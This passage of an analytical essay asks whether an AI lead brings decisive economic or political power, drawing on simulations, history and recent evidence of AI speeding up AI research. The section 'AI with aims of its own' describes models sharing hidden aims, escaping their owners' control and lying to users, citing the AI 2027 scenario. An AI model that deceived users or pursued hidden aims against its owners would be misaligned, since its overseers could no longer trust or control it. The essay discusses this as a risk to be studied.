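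A shortage of chips can therefore hold back the leader, unless it invests heavily enough to escape it. In this case the lead would start to grow if μ rose from 0.05 to about 0.065. Sytsma scaled μ so that 0.065 means spending roughly 6.5 per cent of national income on extra AI infrastructure. By comparison, five large technology companies were expected to invest about $700 billion in 2026, which is about 2.5 per cent of American output.

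### What 4,000 simulations found

Nobody knows most of these numbers, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn at random from wide ranges. In each run the leader had a head start of 3 to 24 months, after which its initial advantages faded. The table shows the outcomes after 20 years.

| Head start | Capital | Lead fades away (%) | Leader at least 100 times richer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
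| 3 months | Fast | 20.4 | 45.8 |
| 3 months | Slow | 23.6 | 38.8 |
| 6 months | Fast | 20.2 | 52.8 |
| 6 months | Slow | 22.2 | 44.8 |
| 12 months | Fast | 20.6 | 56.6 |
| 12 months | Slow | 20.0 | 45.6 |
| 24 months | Fast | 21.6 | 62.0 |
| 24 months | Slow | 20.2 | 58.4 |

A longer head start made extreme gaps more common but hardly changed how often the lead faded. In the remaining runs, the lead was growing slowly. On average, the leader was only about 30 per cent richer after 20 years. It would have to grow about 26 percentage points faster than the follower every year to become a hundred times richer in that time.

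Most runs diverged because of the range Sytsma chose for λx, so these percentages are not probabilities. Sytsma drew each number uniformly, which treats every value in its range as equally likely. The range for λx runs from −0.30 to 0.50, so about five-eighths of it is positive, and in this model a positive λx always makes a lead grow.

Technology was self-reinforcing in 1,942 of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, or 96 per cent. It should have been self-reinforcing (a positive λx) in about 2,500 of the 4,000 runs, so roughly 78 per cent of those reached the gap, compared with only about 5 per cent of the others. Whether the model is alarming or fairly reassuring therefore depends on how sure one is that AI progress feeds on itself.

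The top of the range is based on a guess. Sytsma started from an estimate that the efficiency of AI software doubles every six months, and assumed that a leader with automated research would make it improve four times as fast. Sytsma also assumed that half of the progress matters for the wider economy and that a quarter of the speed-up remains after rivals copy the leader, which gives a λx of about 0.5. If only a tenth remained, the upper limit would be about 0.2, and positive values of λx would make up about two-fifths of the range instead of five-eighths.

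The strength of copying is also constant in the model, but a follower actually has more to copy when it is further behind. Sytsma notes that if the model allowed for this, the gap would become very large but would not grow without limit.

### Trying to stop the leader

Sytsma next considered two policy packages that the follower might use to prevent a hundredfold gap after the leader had become five times richer. "Full-stack denial" restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and slows its construction of data centres. "Ecosystem containment" uses technical standards and purchasing rules to keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets.

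| Measure | Hundredfold gap avoided with self-reinforcing technology (%) | Avoided without it (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Weak denial | 3.0 | 30.1 |
| Medium denial | 6.2 | 67.5 |
| Strong denial | 11.5 | 92.8 |
| Weak containment | 0.3 | 9.6 |
| Medium containment | 0.6 | 14.5 |
| Strong containment | 0.8 | 19.3 |

The last column is based on only about 80 runs. Denial works better in those runs because the leads depend on turning income into hardware, which restrictions can interrupt. When technology is self-reinforcing, even strong denial delayed the hundredfold gap by only about 1.3 years on average. Strong denial succeeded about a quarter of the time if the follower acted earlier, so Sytsma concludes that when a country acts may matter more than how forcefully it acts.

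A follower with a fifth of the leader's income may not be able to deny the leader anything. Today the United States, as the leader, restricts China's access to chips. China could similarly restrict US access to the minerals it controls, but the model does not show whether China would still have enough leverage once its income was a fifth of that of the United States.

### If people are still needed

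All these results assume that AI can fully replace human labour. In the model, ten AI workers as productive as people add as much as ten extra people would, however few humans there are to work with them. But Demirer and colleagues found that, among programmers, the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and human effort was only 0.25, far lower than the model assumes.

Suppose the leader has ten AI workers for every person, the follower has one, and each AI worker is as productive as a human. If AI workers can fully replace people, the leader has 11 workers per person to the follower's 2, or 5.5 times as much labour. With an elasticity of 0.25, the leader's effective labour is only about 1.26 times the follower's. Even a thousand AI workers per person would barely raise that figure, because people would be the bottleneck.

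In an appendix on partial replacement, Sytsma argues that a decisive advantage could still arise because human limits matter less as AI becomes more common. That is true only if the elasticity is above 1, because below 1 human limits matter more as AI becomes more common. The figure of 0.25 comes from software development with the tools of the past few years, and better AI may remove the need for people to check its work. Until it does, the model probably exaggerates how much income a lead in AI brings.

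Sytsma also assumes that AI systems do what their owners want, and leaves out alliances and political reactions. The model does not show that a much richer country could give orders to a poorer one.

### Late adoption in poorer countries

A gap can also open when everybody eventually gets the same technology. *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026), from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, compares this to a cycling race. A 30-second lead on the flat becomes a longer distance downhill, because riders cover more road in 30 seconds at a higher speed. Similarly, Davidson's economy that is always 14 years ahead gains a larger lead in output when growth speeds up.

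In this model, output is Y = (K/f)^f × (L/(1 − f))^(1 − f), where K is capital, L is labour and f is the share of tasks that machines do. Societies can add machines much faster than workers, so growth speeds up as f rises. The richest economies automate all their tasks over 15 years and then grow by 18 per cent a year. Poorer countries follow the same path ten years later.

The delay arises because employers buy machines only when they are cheaper than workers. If a robot costs $50,000 a year, an employer in Seattle saves money by replacing a worwho earns $65,000, but an employer in Lilongwe, Malawi, loses money by replacing one who earns $2,000. Allen applied the same reasoning to spinning machines. If the cost of machines halves every three years, a country where they cost ten times as much relative to labour would adopt them about ten years later.

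After 25 years, average income in the developing world is about a fifth of what it would have been without the delay. Most of this gap arises because ten years of growth at 18 per cent multiplies income by about 5.2, so the result depends heavily on the growth rate. In one set of forecasts, AI experts expected growth of about 5 per cent in 2050 if AI progressed rapidly. At that rate, ten years of growth multiplies income by only about 1.6.

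Coefficient Giving describes four possible futures after this period. If growth settles at the same high rate everywhere, the gap stays at about fivefold. If the boost from AI is temporary, poorer countries catch up once it fades at the frontier. If growth keeps speeding up, the gap widens dramatically. If poorer countries instead grow faster than rich ones, the gap closes.

The assumption that poorer countries will complete the same path may be too optimistic. Income per person in Mali was about a fifth of Britain's in 1800 and is about a twenty-fifth now. One reader of a draft pointed out that many countries have still not fully adopted electricity. AI could also make catching up harder by automating the low-wage factory work through which some poor countries became rich. But AI might spread faster than earlier machines because it can supply expertise a country lacks, such as chemical engineering.

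The model does not describe competition between the United States and China, because it counts China among the leading economies. It does show that a lead can bring large relative gains without secrecy or export controls if followers are slow to use technology they could in principle buy.

### Evidence that AI speeds up AI research

The RAND model's results depend almost entirely on whether technology is self-reinforcing, a question on which researchers have only recently obtained some data. Between August and October 2026, a team from METR studied Anthropic's internal records for 11 weeks and interviewed about 15 of its employees. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The team was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain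 this, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to help from AI.

The estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how the team analysed the tests, and it falls to 1.4 when the data include other companies' models. Faster coding also does not translate directly into faster progress. Anthropic reported that its staff were adding eight times as much code per day as before AI. From this, Thomas Kwa of METR concluded, in a post listed in METR's *Notes*, that coding agents had plausibly more than doubled what each researcher could do, which is still a much smaller gain than eightfold.

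The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Daniel Kokotajlo, changed its views sharply after METR's assessment. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4 per cent chance that this would happen by November 2026. All the forecasters now expect that, unless companies deliberately slow down, AI will probably become so good at research in 2027 that a company would rather keep it than the best human researchers. They give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually everything before 2028.

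They reached these dates partly by simple extrapolation, which pointed to dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. They also ran their existing model and kept only the simulated futures in which AI was speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November 2026, which gave a median of February 2027. The date moved later when they also required a speed-up of 1.2 times in May. The group admits that its model failed to predict the current pace and that it does not yet know why, which is a reason to be cautious about the new dates too. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra projects even faster progress, with superintelligence within a year, but calls this a naive extrapolation that holds only if the acceleration compounds.

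A sceptic could explain Anthropic's speed-up without any feedback from AI. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, points out that OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Nobody credited coding agents with that speed-up, because they were not good enough then. Anthropic's models had no such jump in 2024 but had a similar one in late 2025. Each company has therefore sped up once, and Anthropic may simply have benefited from reasoning training later than OpenAI did.

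This explanation fits the lower figure of 1.4 for the industry as a whole. METR partly agrees, since it thought that factors other than AI assistance had played a larger role in late 2025. The two sides disagree mainly about the months since then, and Anthropic removed much of the best evidence on that period from the published assessment. Epoch AI's results also suggest that training explains some of the recent gains. The one measure on which it found no acceleration allows models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Developers have not focused on those conditions in recent training.

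Data from OpenAI avoid this problem, because they measure models before any reasoning training. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026 by the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, shows how well successive models predict text they have not seen. The measure, perplexity, is roughly the number of equally likely options a model is choosing between when it predicts the next piece of text, so lower is better. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyses the figures for 13 models, tested on OpenAI's own code. Perplexity fell by about 2 per cent a year until February 2026 and by about 14 per cent a year after that, about seven times as fast (its logarithm fell by 0.022 and then 0.156 a year).

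The LessWrong user gw objected in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that public information explains most of this jump. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for about two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as the result of two years of research arriving at once. The company may therefore have fixed its problems, applied a backlog of ideas that humans had developed, and used computing power it previously couldn't use well. Progress should slow once the backlog is exhausted if gw is right, but stay fast or speed up if AI is responsible. A few models released within one year are not yet enough evidence to tell which explanation is correct.

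Better prediction and greater capability do not always go together, either. Anthropic's successive Sonnet models became more capable but predicted text almost equally well. In OpenAI's data for 2026, prediction improved suddenly while capability indices stayed on trend. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR researchers suggest models differ in how well they use additional output, which could hide some of the improvement.

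The evidence that AI now speeds up AI research is fairly good, but the size of the effect is very uncertain. Nor does this evidence show that λx is positive, because λx describes the gap between two competitors, and the follower's AI helps its researchers too. Suppose AI speeds up the leader's research by 1.7 times, while a follower half a year behind gets the 1.2-times speedup that the leader had in May. Over the next six months, the leader makes about ten months' worth of progress at the old pace and the follower makes about seven. The gap grows by three months' worth of progress unless the follower can copy that much from the leader.

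Lifland and colleagues think China could copy far more. If an American company soon trains an AI that can replace its best researchers, they expect China will probably be able to steal the training method, and perhaps the model's weights. With the weights and enough chips, a Chinese company could use the same AI to speed up its own research.

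## What the cases share and where AI differs

Stolen designs helped end the American monopoly on the atomic bomb, and a stolen model could likewise shorten a lead in AI. The table shows how far each step of the claim held in the main historical cases and what limited it.

| Case | Output | Conversion | Control | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spain in Mexico and Peru | Partly: experience helped, but allies supplied local knowledge | Yes, with local allies and probably disease | Partly: Cortés defied his superior | Yes: long enough to take both empires |
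| Britain, 1760–1860 | Yes, with coal, cotton and a large market | Yes: wealth, and access to Chinese ports | No: workers and machines left despite the bans | Yes: about a century |
| German chemistry to 1914 | Yes | Partly: led in dyes, but not in industry as a whole | Partly: Americans obtained the patents after the war | Partly: until the First World War |
| American industry to 1914 | Yes, with cheap ore and a large population | Partly: largest economy, small army | No: methods spread freely | Yes: Germany was still behind in the 1930s |
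| Codebreaking | Yes | Yes at sea, but not on Crete | Yes: the secret held | Yes, with a gap in 1942 |
| Atomic bomb, 1945–1949 | Yes, with huge factories | Partly: few Soviet concessions | Partly: spies copied the design | Partly: four years |
| Soviet computing | Partly: good designs, too few machines | No: too few civilian users | Partly: ministries guarded their data | No: it never led |
| Japanese electronics | Yes | Partly: large exports, slow use of computers in services | Partly: American pressure limited price-cutting | No: Japan fell back in the 1990s |
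| American computing | Yes, after decades | Partly: military victories, but no lasting control of Afghanistan | Partly: control of network hubs, not of computers | Yes |

People remember most of these cases because capability made a difference, so the table can't show how often it does. It is better evidence of what skilled countries lacked when they failed to gain power. Usually they lacked a complement to that skill, such as aircraft over Crete or enough working computers in Soviet offices.

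Rivals learned from the leader in nearly every case, but they could get a design much faster than they could build factories and train workers. They got designs by hiring a craftsman, recruiting a spy or taking a machine apart. The Soviet Union obtained IBM computers and the design of the Nagasaki bomb, but it still had to build the factories. A leader that had scarce complements, such as factories and trained workers, usually stayed ahead longer than one that had only a secret, although Bletchley Park is an exception.

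People who directed the use of knowledge gained power from it more often than the people who had the knowledge. Truman decided how to use the bomb, while the physicist Leo Szilard could not get a petition to him. Cortés and Pizarro were exceptions who used their own skill to take power, though fellow Spaniards soon killed Pizarro. In British and American industry, thousands of firms shared the knowledge and nobody directed them all. Governments benefited mainly because they could tax and borrow from a richer country. An AI company owns its model as firmly as the American army owned the bomb, but it earns money mostly by letting customers use the model.

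Writers who expect AI to break with this history point to five differences.

### Copies of a skilled worker

A company can add AI workers by renting more chips, so the supply of cognitive labour grows with investment. The price of AI output per token (roughly a word or part of one) has also been falling at least ninefold a year, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), a paper by the White House Council of Economic Advisers.

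The supply of chips limits how many copies of an AI model a company can run. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reports Dwarkesh Patel's argument that computing power could become more than ten times as expensive, because AI systems will do such valuable work that their owners will outbid everyone else for chips. If a company spends $100 million a year on chips and each copy of its model needs $10,000 worth, it can run 10,000 copies. If the price of chips rises tenfold, the same budget supports only 1,000 copies, and much of the gain from AI goes to whoever owns or makes the chips. Patel expects the shortage to last until robots do most of the work in chipmaking.

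AI is easier to multiply than human talent because it can be copied, but that also makes it harder to keep from others. A French manufacturer who hired a Lancashire mechanic got one skilled worker, while a thief with a model's weights and enough chips can run as many copies of the model as its owner can.

### Users who need less training

Jeffrey Ding theorises that a country gains from a new technology once it has enough engineers to apply it. AI might itself supply the skill needed to apply it. Scott Alexander, a doctor and blogger, argues in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that people can consult AI much as a lawyer consults a paralegal, without waiting for their employer to install anything. He cites one study in which 76 per cent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19 to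 79 per cent in a year.

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor dispute this kind of evidence in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025). Many doctors who use AI use it only to transcribe their notes. In 2024 about 12 per cent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11 per cent the year before. Almost a year after OpenAI added reasoning models to ChatGPT, fewer than 1 per cent of its users chose one on any given day.

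The last figure also shows how quickly such a barrier can fall. When OpenAI released GPT-5, it had the software choose the model automatically, and the use of reasoning models rose dramatically without users having to learn anything.

Redesigning an organisation is harder. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that air traffic control still relies on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although everyone can see the drawbacks. AI could tell a factory owner how to rearrange the machines, but the owner would still have to pay for a new building and persuade the staff. AI would also give the same advice to the owner's foreign competitors, so if it does make skilled users less scarce, the leader's rivals will benefit too.

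### Robots that build factories

Earlier technologies sometimes helped produce their own complements. A steam engine could pump out the mine that supplied its coal. AI could go much further by designing robots that build power stations, chip factories and more robots. Its owner would then depend far less on people who own foundries, such as Birch in the example of the two pump companies.

That stage is some way off. Clark describes Tactus, a glove from Meta that records touch and position in fine detail as its wearer handles objects. Companies still have to collect such data from human hands before they can teach robots the same skills. Alexander concedes that robots and refitted factories are harder to introduce than software, but expects AI to help with the engineering and the paperwork.

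Robots also need materials. The International Energy Agency estimates that by 2030 data centres alone could require more than a tenth of today's world supply of gallium, a metal used in chips. A robot army might replace soldiers who refuse to join a coup, but other complements, such as a court's authority or an ally's trust, cannot be manufactured.

### Faster than laws and rivals

The Soviet Union had four years to respond to the American bomb, and Britain's competitors had decades to learn its methods. If AI did decades of research in a year, a leader could gain a great deal before rivals copied the work or parliaments regulated it.

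In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that real-world conditions limit how fast AI can learn. The program AlphaZero mastered chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar cycle, as better software allowed more realistic driving, which produced better data. But the cars had to be safe enough for public roads at each stage, and the process took more than two decades.

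Alexander replies that a teenager learns to drive in a few months of irregular practice, so the delay must come partly from how little today's AI learns from each example, and better AI could learn more. This is a good answer about driving, but it works less well for a drug trial, because even the cleverest researchers have to wait to see whether the patients recover.

Alexander also thinks the most eager users will set the pace, especially AI companies, governments and armies. These users matter most for power, but a rival's companies and army can be just as eager. Microsoft estimated in November 2025 that even Israel, which ranked last of the seven countries with a model in the top 200, was only 11 months behind the American frontier. That gap is small if progress is steady, but it matters much more if progress keeps accelerating.

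### AI with aims of its own

Everyone who has employed clever people has had to deal with the fact that they have aims of their own. Cortés defied the governor who had sent him, and Klaus Fuchs gave the design of the atomic bomb to the Soviet Union. Employers coped because they could pay, dismiss or punish people, and because people seldom all want the same thing.

Copies of one AI model might all share an aim that their owner doesn't know about, so the owner could lose control of the entire workforce at once. *AI 2027*, a scenario by Alexander, Daniel Kokotajlo and others, includes a version of this outcome. Kokotajlo told the New York Times, in remarks quoted by Prospect, that AIs already appeared to lie to users, although nobody had instructed or trained them to.

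Narayanan and Kapoor think people can keep control of AI without first giving it the right values, and that doing so doesn't look especially hard. They expect companies to avoid poorly controlled systems because such systems make too many mistakes to be profitable. Alexander's counterexample is the chatbot Grok, which called itself "MechaHitler" after an untested update in 2025. Its owner briefly took it down, and millions of people kept using it after it was restored. The case suggests that customers do not always punish a company for poor control, though an offensive chatbot is much less serious than a rebellion.

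If developers do learn to make models obedient, the same uniformity would give the models' owners a more loyal workforce than any king has had. Control could be much weaker or much stronger than in the past, and history is less useful for answering this question than for answering the other four.

### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet, which they call "normal" technologies even though they transformed society. They expect AI's largest effects to take decades. They argue that the important question about AI is how much power it brings, not how intelligent it is. They define power as the ability to modify one's environment, and think humans gained it more through technology than through raw intelligence.

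A related argument in philosophy supports them. Andrew Jaegle (2022) and a co-author argue that intelligence belongs to an agent together with its surroundings, including tools, language and other people. A surgeon without an operating theatre can do much less for a patient, and on this view is a less intelligent system.

According to Narayanan and Kapoor, AI has an effect only after people turn a new method into a product and then change how they work to use it. They say that many of the limits on AI's power lie outside it, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. This fits the history of electric motors and Soviet computing, which were limited by shortages of suitable factory layouts, spare parts and cooperative ministries.

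But they define power differently from Michael Mann, for whom it means getting other people to do things. Electricity, for example, greatly increased humanity's power over nature but gave its inventors little power over other people. Their argument is therefore a good reason to doubt that better AI will quickly make a country rich, but a weaker reason to doubt that a few people could use AI to spy on or overpower others, since that might require far less adoption.

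They also deny that AI could be more intelligent than people who work with AI. Their claim is nearly true by definition, since any improvement in the AI also improves the team. In chess, a person with a computer could once beat the computer alone, but human help no longer improves the play of the best programs. Even if people working with AI always outperform AI alone, a country whose people work with better AI would have an advantage.

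Narayanan and Kapoor also object that nobody can rank intelligence on a single scale. Alexander replies that size has the same problem, since a snake 40 feet long and six inches wide is longer than a person but narrower, yet everyone agrees that a jumbo jet is larger than both. This is a convincing answer to the objection about ranking intelligence, but it does not show that intelligence brings power.

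Other critics mainly dislike the word "normal". *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?* observes that people moved to work that used their brains when machines replaced muscle, and asks what they will do when machines replace brains too. If AI takes over most human work within a few decades, the change will be extraordinary however gradually it comes. Narayanan and Kapoor have since said that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they and the *AI 2027* team still disagree sharply about the next decade. Narayanan and Kapoor expect gradual economic growth, while the *AI 2027* team thinks superintelligence and swarms of machines around the sun are possible.

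### Predictions from 2025

Some of these forecasts can already be checked. In September 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that AI researchers were nowhere close to recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly makes better AI. A year later, METR found that AI was probably already speeding up Anthropic's research. Humans still direct that work, but "nowhere close" is no longer fair. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI does achieve recursive self-improvement.

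They also expected AI to far outperform humans at relatively few real-world mental tasks. After the results of 2026, mathematics looks like one of them.

"AI as Normal Technology" predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained humans at two test tasks, forecasting world events and persuading people to act against their own interests. By mid-2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, AI had overtaken the typical member of the public at forecasting but not the best human forecasters. The institute extrapolated that AI would match them around mid-2027. In a 2025 experiment, GPT-4 usually won debates against people when it had personal details about its opponents, but changing someone's opinion in a debate is easier than getting them to act against their own interests.

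Their predictions about adoption have held up better. They said in 2025 that the world of 2027 would look "pretty much like the world in 2025", and national productivity figures are so far consistent with that. An O'Reilly article forecasts that developers won't routinely create software for each customer on the spot for decades, however fast AI improves. A year is too short to test the timescale, but the gap between the code that programmers write with AI and the software they release suggests that faster AI progress alone would not bring the change sooner.

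Kokotajlo's predictions show the same pattern. Narayanan and Kapoor call the technical predictions in his 2021 essay *What 2026 looks like* "eerily accurate", but say he got even the direction of the social effects mostly wrong, and he has conceded this. Believers in fast AI have therefore been more accurate about what the models can do, and sceptics about how quickly society changes as a result.

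### AI as a social technology

Henry Farrell, who studied network hubs with Abraham Newman, thinks neither camp has much to say about how AI will change relations between people. In *Understanding AI as a social technology* (2025), he argues that technologies spread slowly partly because people fight over who will benefit from them, which would make the delay political as well as a matter of learning.

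He and the statistician Cosma Shalizi developed the idea in *AI as Social Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in May 2026. They compare large language models to markets and bureaucracies, which also help people with limited minds cope with a complicated world. A price or a census category does this by keeping a few facts and discarding the rest. A language model does something similar with an enormous body of text.

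These simplifications benefit some people at the expense of others. In nineteenth-century Chicago, merchants sorted grain into a few grades so that buyers didn't have to inspect every load. Grain elevator owners learned to mix good grain with bad until the mixture just qualified for a higher grade. They kept the profit, and farmers felt robbed by a system whose unfairness was hard to explain.

The opposing view is that AI will make organisations obey their leaders. Dean Ball, later the main drafter of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, wrote in 2025 that a chief executive's orders get a little distorted at every level of management. He expected that millions of AI agents would instead carry out managers' orders without question. Justin Bullock and colleagues argued that one vast AI system could do all of a bureaucracy's work, though they warned of harm to liberty.

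Farrell and Shalizi answer that carrying out orders is only part of what officials do. During the Second World War, the American War Production Board had to weigh the army's needs against those of civilians, and no formula could determine how much of one was worth giving up for the other. Officials at every level have to settle such conflicts, which the leader's orders seldom resolve.

Subordinates will also keep protecting themselves. Chinese leaders have judged provincial officials by economic growth, so officials learned to manipulate the growth figures. If leaders rely on AI-written reports instead, officials can manipulate the documents that the AI reads. Under Mao, provincial officials exaggerated harvests, the central government took grain that the peasants needed, and more than 30 million people starved. A model trained to avoid awkward subjects could leave rulers with similar blind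 spots. Farrell and Shalizi also cite an argument that repression deprives AI of the data it needs to predict unrest, because frightened people hide what they think.

This argument is strong when applied to governing but weaker when applied to seizing power, because the plotters of a coup need AI to follow a few simple orders for a few days, not to balance the aims of a whole society. Farrell and Shalizi also concentrate on language models and set aside uses of AI in science, such as predicting protein shapes. A government could turn a scientific discovery into a weapon without making its bureaucracy more obedient.

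Their scepticism has held up better than one forecast they report. Soon after the 2024 election, one of them asked a person close to Elon Musk's programme of government cuts whether dismissing so many experts would endanger national security. The person replied that it didn't matter, because AI would match human intelligence in 2026 and the government would have to abolish most of the jobs anyway. In December 2026 the American government still depended on human officials.

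### The White House and a second Great Divergence

In January 2026, the White House Council of Economic Advisers asked whether AI would separate rich and poor countries as the Industrial Revolution had. It compared countries on investment, model performance and adoption, and found the United States first on most measures, China second and the European Union third, but it did not give a firm answer to its question.

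The United States had about 74 per cent of the computing power in the council's data, which cover only 10 to 20 per cent of the world total. Its lead in the use of AI is much smaller. Americans account for 19 per cent of ChatGPT's traffic, and middle-income countries made up half of the world's use of generative AI in 2024.

The comparison assumes that a country that leads in AI investment and models will also lead in growth. France's lead in science did not make it the first industrial country, and the council acknowledges that productivity gains can arrive decades after the investment. The council cites Kenneth Pomeranz's book for the original divergence, but Pomeranz put great weight on coal and land in the Americas. The nearest equivalents today are probably electricity and minerals, where China has the advantage.

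Some of the council's reasoning is hasty. It lists forecasts that AI will raise output by from 1 to more than 45 per cent, then suggests that the investment boom seems to rule out the lowest ones, because AI investment added to output at an annual rate of 1.3 per cent in early 2025. But the forecasts mostly concern what AI will have added after about ten years, and building a data centre raises output during construction even if the centre later stands half empty. The council also finds it unsurprising that members of Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on AI supply chains, have grown more than twice as fast as the G7 countries since late 2022, but most of that growth came before the partnership existed.

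The council analyses only AI that can do some human tasks but not all. It cites the economist Robin Hanson's estimate that full automation could make the economy grow by 45 per cent a year, and leaves that case for others to study. Yet the models by Forethought and RAND produce their largest gaps between countries under full automation. The council's description of existing AI is also out of date. It said that AI agents could not carry out substantial projects by themselves, but within a year the best models were often finishing a day's programming work.

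The administration wants to achieve American dominance partly by exporting AI, whereas Parliament once tried to protect Britain's lead by banning the export of machinery. Exports could make other countries dependent on American suppliers, much as banks depend on SWIFT. But if the buyers use AI well, they will grow richer too, making a second Great Divergence less likely.
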